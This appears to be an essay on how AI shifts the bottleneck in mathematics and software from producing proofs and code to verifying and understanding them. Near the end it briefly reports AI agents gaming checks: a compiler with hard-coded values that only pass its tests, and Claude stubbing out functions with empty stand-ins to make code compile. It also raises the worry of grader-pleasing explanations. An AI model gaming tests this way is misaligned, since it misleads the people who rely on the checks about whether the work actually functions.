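Researchers want problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and they used to judge this partly by how far earlier attempts had got. Tao thinks AI has evened out these differences in many areas, so nobody can tell which problems are still worth a long project. The line between problems AI can and can't solve is also unclear, because the technology changes too quickly and AI companies don't publish their failures.

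Tao wrote that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now lead others to attack it with a massive amount of AI before the original project has had time to develop. Mathematicians may therefore keep promising directions to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. According to Weinreich, OpenAI announced on the same day that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

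A month later, the October release made the danger more concrete. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, who had expected to see a few of his problems in the release. He found that it included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, even in a grant proposal. Other mathematicians could easily conclude that they should mention fewer open problems, though Tao presented secrecy as a risk and gave no evidence that it had become common.

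Calegari doesn't think problems are running out. He writes that the release brought very little progress on the main questions of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. He argues that even a complete solution would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. Tao agrees that mathematics has no end, but he worries about finding a problem that a person can work on for years without wasting the effort. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, reaches a similar but more optimistic conclusion and identifies imagination as the main bottleneck.

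### Math 2.0 and the claim from March

On October 9 Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0". He had planned it more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but changed it significantly because of recent events. The lecture mainly contrasted proof scarcity, in which proofs are rare and take great expertise to find, with proof abundance, in which they arrive faster than mathematicians can handle them. In his Stanford talk that spring, Tao had compared this shift to the one in genetics, where data was once hard to get and is now abundant.

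In the lecture, Tao also explains why AI improved so quickly at mathematics. Proofs can be verified objectively and handled entirely on a computer, and there is a large, high-quality literature to learn from. He argues that AI companies concentrated on solving mathematical problems because few other tasks have all three advantages.

In March, Tao said that AI had made ideas so easy to generate that verification was now the bottleneck. By October, he was treating verifiability as one reason proofs had become easy to produce. If this is right, what remains scarce will mostly be work that nobody can check objectively, such as explaining a proof or choosing a problem.

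Tao had already raised some of these problems in March. He told Patel that people had to assess which ideas move a subject forward, and that this can take a very long time. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) reports that he also expected choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result to become scarce skills. His thread about cars was mostly about what people learn while looking for a proof. So he did not discover these problems only once Lean had taken care of correctness.

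Tao's views changed in three ways. In March, he thought that AI had made ideas easy to generate but solved any given problem only 1 or 2 percent of the time, whereas by October he was talking about an abundance of finished proofs. His August essay treated checking a proof and learning from it as stages of one process, though he had previously discussed them separately. Finally, in March he wanted mathematicians to publish large collections of open problems for AI to attempt, but by September he feared that they would stop sharing open problems at all.

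"Verification" is therefore a poor name for the bottleneck Tao described in the autumn, unless the word covers everything that happens to a proof after someone finds it. He used it almost that broadly in March, which makes his claim easier to defend but less informative.

### Will AI do the rest as well?

Explaining and choosing may simply be the next tasks that AI learns. Recent judgements about its limits have not lasted long. In a November talk, Avigad said that as late as January he had still been telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. A few days after Avigad's talk, Tao told a Harvard audience that AI still could not write a good textbook (FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*). That may be true of the models available in November 2026, but it may not hold for later ones.

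AI already helps some mathematicians with the later stages. Matt Baker has used it to better understand ideas that interest him, and he considers such understanding the purpose of research (*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker, 2026). Tao had some help from a chatbot with his account of the Jacobian counterexample.

Developers could also try to train models to explain. Sanderson's question about where each idea comes from is specific enough for an AI grader to apply at every step. But models trained for the grader's approval might learn to write explanations that it rates as clear but that teach people little, much like the over-polished proofs Tao describes. AI will therefore probably improve more slowly at explaining than at proving. It could still learn to explain well, since a good grader could be trained on which explanations helped readers.

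AI might learn to select important results too. Tao objected in March that importance depends on what people do with an idea over many years. But AI systems can build on a new theorem almost immediately, as in the October papers that cited each other. If they keep doing this, it might take only weeks to see which results prove useful. That would show which results are useful to AI systems, but people might find others more valuable.

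Even with perfect explanations, there would be a limit to how much people can learn. Cohn argues that nobody understands anything deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher. If better explanations cut the time needed to master a result from 100 hours to 10, someone who spends 1,500 hours a year on this could master 150 results instead of 15. That is still less than half the number of results OpenAI released in one day.

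That limit matters if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, because their time will remain scarce however good the models get. It doesn't matter if the aim is only to prove as many theorems as possible, since AI systems can go on doing that without human readers.

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, gives a practical reason for wanting people to understand (*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai, 2026, another guest post on Tao's blog). He imagines an AI system designing a one-terawatt fusion power plant that works on principles no human had thought of. The system may prove that the plant is safe, but a theorem applies only within a mathematical model, and someone has to judge whether the model fits the real plant. Sahai wants communities of mathematically trained people who can make that judgment before anyone starts building.

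Sahai considers two objections. The first is that people could let AI judge the model as well. He calls this a serious position, but says people would then be making enormous decisions for reasons that no human community understands. The second is that AI might make each mathematician so effective that fewer are needed. He replies that deep understanding takes time and that each person can do only so much.

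Sahai's argument is strongest for results that people will act on, such as the design of a power plant. It is much weaker as a reason to have someone study every obscure theorem. He also doesn't estimate how many consequential designs people would have to judge each year, so it is hard to tell whether the world needs a few hundred more mathematicians or several hundred thousand.

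## Does the same argument hold for software?

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, made a similar argument about software three weeks before Patel published his interview with Tao. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) warned that AI was speeding up software production faster than people could learn to verify it. Programmers took up AI early and keep detailed records of who wrote each piece of code, who reviewed it and whether someone later removed it. Software therefore offers better evidence than mathematics about what people do when they produce more than they can check.

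### Proof as a replacement for reading

Programmers mostly check code by testing it and having a colleague read it. De Moura doubts that either method can keep up with AI. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. One person made that mistake in one library, and AI now writes code far faster and for every kind of software. People also read code less closely when it is good enough most of the time.

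De Moura wants AI systems to prove that their code is correct. A test runs a program on particular inputs, while a proof covers every possible input. Suppose an encryption program takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others. All its answers are right, so it passes its tests, but an attacker who measures the delays may be able to work out the key. If the programmers require a proof that the running time does not depend on the key, the AI system can't supply one, so the programmers learn about the flaw before anyone uses the program.

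De Moura argues that people should have to trust only a proof assistant's kernel, which is short enough to audit completely and independent of the company that sells the AI. He created the proof assistant Lean, so he has an interest in this answer. Tao told Patel that AI had moved the bottleneck, but de Moura thinks specifying and verifying software was always harder than writing it, which would mean that AI has worsened a bottleneck that already existed.

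Programmers rarely proved their code correct before AI because proofs cost too much. In *Prediction* (2025), Martin Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about half a day's work for each line of code. For most software, a proof would cost more than the bugs it prevented, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

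Kleppmann expected AI to make such proofs take far less work. He would then trust AI-written code more than handwritten code, and he wouldn't read it, just as programmers now don't read the machine code their compilers produce. The hard part would be stating exactly what the program should do.

By February 2026, an AI agent in an experiment at de Moura's organization had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. The agent then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte always returns the original. No set of tests could establish this, because there are too many possible files. But the exact statement of the theorem matters. This one doesn't require compressed files to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Other theorems or tests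 have to check that the program actually makes files smaller.

### What checking costs a firm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of having AI do each task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first cost falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the second falls slowly, if at all, because verification depends on human time and experience.

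Suppose AI can do a job worth $100 for $5. If verifying the work costs $20, the firm gains $75. If verifying it costs $200, a firm that verifies loses $105, while a firm that doesn't gains $95 as long as nothing goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip verification, because they keep the gain and other people bear much of the damage from mistakes. Measured output would rise while hidden problems accumulated.

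They use "trust" to mean confidence that a result is fit to use, backed by someone who will answer for it if it isn't. They therefore expect that firms able to guarantee or insure AI's work will profit as the work becomes cheap. They also expect a shortage of people who can verify that work, because experts learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it for years, and AI is taking over the routine versions. Mathematics could face the same shortage if students stop writing the kinds of proofs that teach them to referee.

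This is a theoretical model, and its conclusions depend on verification staying difficult. Catalini and colleagues reject using AI to check AI as a way to make it easier, because the checker may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. A proof assistant avoids this problem by applying fixed rules. De Moura and Kleppmann therefore offer a way to make verification easier, but only for requirements that someone can state precisely. For example, someone can define what it means for a program's running time not to depend on a key, but nobody can define as precisely what it means for customers to find the program easy to use.

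### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By their main estimate,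 AI had raised a developer's output by 46 percent by the end of the study. Pull requests also grew larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Review changed even more than output.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

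For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it later had 310, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Based on the shares in the table, people commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310, an increase of only about 10 percent per reviewer. Approvals without comment rose from 50 to about 146, and pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

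AI-written code also cost more than a trivial amount. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, a reviewer costs $19 in less than 12 minutes, so careful reading could easily cost more than the AI.

These figures support Tao's view that people can't scale up careful checking as fast as AI scales up production. They are weaker evidence that review was the bottleneck, because this company doubled its output by doing without much of the human review. Reviewers did slow some of the work down, since pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge than similar ones by the same authors. But a software company can choose to merge code that nobody has read, whereas a mathematics journal would lose most of its value if it published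 unread proofs.

The company's code does not seem to have suffered so far. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. Human comments may seldom have prevented serious bugs, AI reviewers may have caught the same ones, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

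AI also helped newer projects more, raising output by about 44 percent in those started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones. The 12 percent gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A shortage of reviewers doesn't obviously explain this difference. New code may be harder to fit into an old program without breaking something, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference too.

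*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the vendor Faros AI for more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91 percent. But they completed only 21 percent more tasks, so they merged about 64 percent more pull requests per task. Slow review can't fully explain that increase, since merged pull requests have already passed review.

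### The people who still read the code

Programmers disagree about whether anyone should read AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one group that sees human review as the obstacle to benefiting from AI and another that wants people involved and accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM holds an extreme form of the first view and instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

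According to the same study, fatigue can lead people who do keep reviewing to skim the code or skip it. He and colleagues quote a description of the work as "an endless stream of AI slop". They also cite research in which the additional code left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. The Erdős problems website has a similar shortage of willing experts.

But code review is also how colleagues learn what is in the program, and an AI reviewer doesn't serve that purpose. A team that leaves the search for bugs to software can still end up with code that none of its members know. Tao makes a similar case for human referees.

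### Where the extra code went

Merged code still has to reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The study matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were likely to be using AI without saying so.

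With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The release figure excludes the most independent AI agents, because they could not publish releases themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values they estimate, the standard formula for such a combination is

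output = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the output of the previous stage and h is human effort, both measured relative to their level before AI. If x doubles and h stays at 1, output rises by 43 percent. If x grows without limit, the first term disappears and output rises by only 59 percent. Part of the gain is lost again at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would therefore raise releases by only about 9 percent if AI helped with nothing but writing it. Autocomplete, the earliest of the tools, did little else, and it raised releases by 10 percent. Agents that work alongside the developer added another 20 percentage points, probably because they also help with later stages.

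The model follows the same logic as Tao's claim, but its human effort includes much more than checking. People also test the program, fit new code into it, decide what to build and prepare the release. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that some of the bottlenecks were technical and mechanical tasks that AI isn't good at. Counting releases also hides some progress, because a developer who puts twice as many features into each release appears to have gained nothing.

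App stores show another limit. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people lack the time to find and try them. The number of apps with at least ten ratings may still have grown, since 14 percent of 100,000 is more than 21 percent of 50,000.

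If the apps are poor, better assessment before release might have helped. If people lack time, the problem is the shortage of attention that Herbert Simon described, and more checking would not solve it. Correct theorems can also go unused.

### A test suite in place of a reader

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The change added about a million lines. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 35 days to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he relied mainly on other checks.

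Bun's existing tests mattered most. They were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all platforms and he had made sure that the tests had really run.

At least two AI reviewers also examined each change. They did not see the author's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught plausible-looking errors that the compiler had accepted. The whole project used about $165,000 of AI at list prices, while Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

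The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has fixed. One involved a line that checked a condition and also added a file to a list. In Rust, the version for developers ran this line, but the version for users left it out, so only that version failed to add the file to the list. The new Bun also fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, so he has reason to present the project favorably. He reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports at least the first claim.

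Tests could replace a reader here because Bun already existed. The old program defined what the new one should do, even in cases the tests didn't cover, and Claude translated it almost line by line. A close equivalent in mathematics is formalizing a proof that someone has already written out.

Tests are a much weaker guide when there is no old program to copy. De Moura describes a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the computer) that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks. It contained fixed values included only to pass its tests, so he expected it to fail outside those tests. Claude took a similar shortcut with Bun when Sumner asked for code that would compile, replacing some functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

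### How closely the two fields match

| | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | The proof establishes the theorem | The program does what people need |
| Full specification | Usually the theorem itself | Rare, except for things like file formats |
| Main automatic check | Proofs, which cover every case | Tests, which cover chosen cases |
| Feedback from use | Slow, as others build on the result | Often fast, through crashes and complaints |
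| Cost of an undetected error | Later theorems may fail | Anything from a misprint to a security breach |
| Maintenance | A proved theorem stays true | Code needs changes as its surroundings change |
| Understanding | A large part of the purpose | Mostly a means to a working program |

Verification is easier to automate in mathematics than in software because a theorem states what its proof must establish. Most software has no such statement. De Moura suggests getting around this by writing a slow, simple program that is obviously right and having AI prove that a fast one always gives the same results. This would work well for compressing files or sorting a list, but not for a program whose users want different things from it. De Moura himself asks who should decide what "correct" means for a voting system. Mathematicians have such disputes too, for example over how to define a quantum field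 theory, but theirs are rarer and involve fewer people.

Software can get by with weaker checks than mathematics because many of its mistakes show up in use. A program crashes or a customer complains, and the team releases a corrected version, often within days. The team can also try a new version on a few users first, as Bun's team did. A false lemma doesn't cause a crash or a complaint that would expose it. Fast feedback is probably part of why the company that He and colleagues studied could cut back on human review without obvious harm.

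Security is the main exception. Heartbleed didn't interfere with anyone's normal use of OpenSSL, so users had no reason to report a problem. A hidden flaw like this resembles a gap in a proof, except that someone may be trying to find and exploit it. The case for replacing human review with formal proof is therefore strongest for encryption and other software that attackers target.

Patel suggested to Tao that the fields differ most in what people want from the work. He said programmers want a program that does something and value understanding if it helps them build it, while mathematicians want a proof largely for what they discover on the way. Tao agreed about mathematics but said software includes different kinds of task. He thought a programmer learns little by writing a web page that does the same thing as a thousand others, and that people should definitely hand such boilerplate code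 to AI.

Tao took software as a model for one kind of mathematics. A company that wants to release a thousand programs wants a way of working that scales, so it doesn't craft each one by hand and learn lessons from it. He thought mathematicians could likewise try competing methods on a thousand problems to see which works best, without caring much about any single answer. The comparison with software holds well for that kind of work, since an automatic check of each answer may be enough.

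Tao was more cautious about code that has to last. Programmers had told him that even when AI writes the first version of a tool, the work of fitting it together with everything else continues. He added that people who haven't learned the skills that come from writing the code may find it harder to maintain. A theorem needs less upkeep, although its Lean proof may stop working when Lean changes.

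Losing understanding therefore harms the two fields at different times. Mathematicians lose something as soon as they accept a proof that nobody understands, because understanding was much of what they wanted. Programmers may not notice the loss until they have to change the code, perhaps years later, and they can't detect it by counting merged pull requests. Messy AI proofs leave mathematicians with a similar technical debt, as Cohn warned.

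Bun's team kept the Rust code as close as they could to the Zig original and put off making it more natural Rust, so that anyone who knew the old program could also follow the new one. When AI writes a program from scratch, the people who maintain it have no earlier version to learn from.
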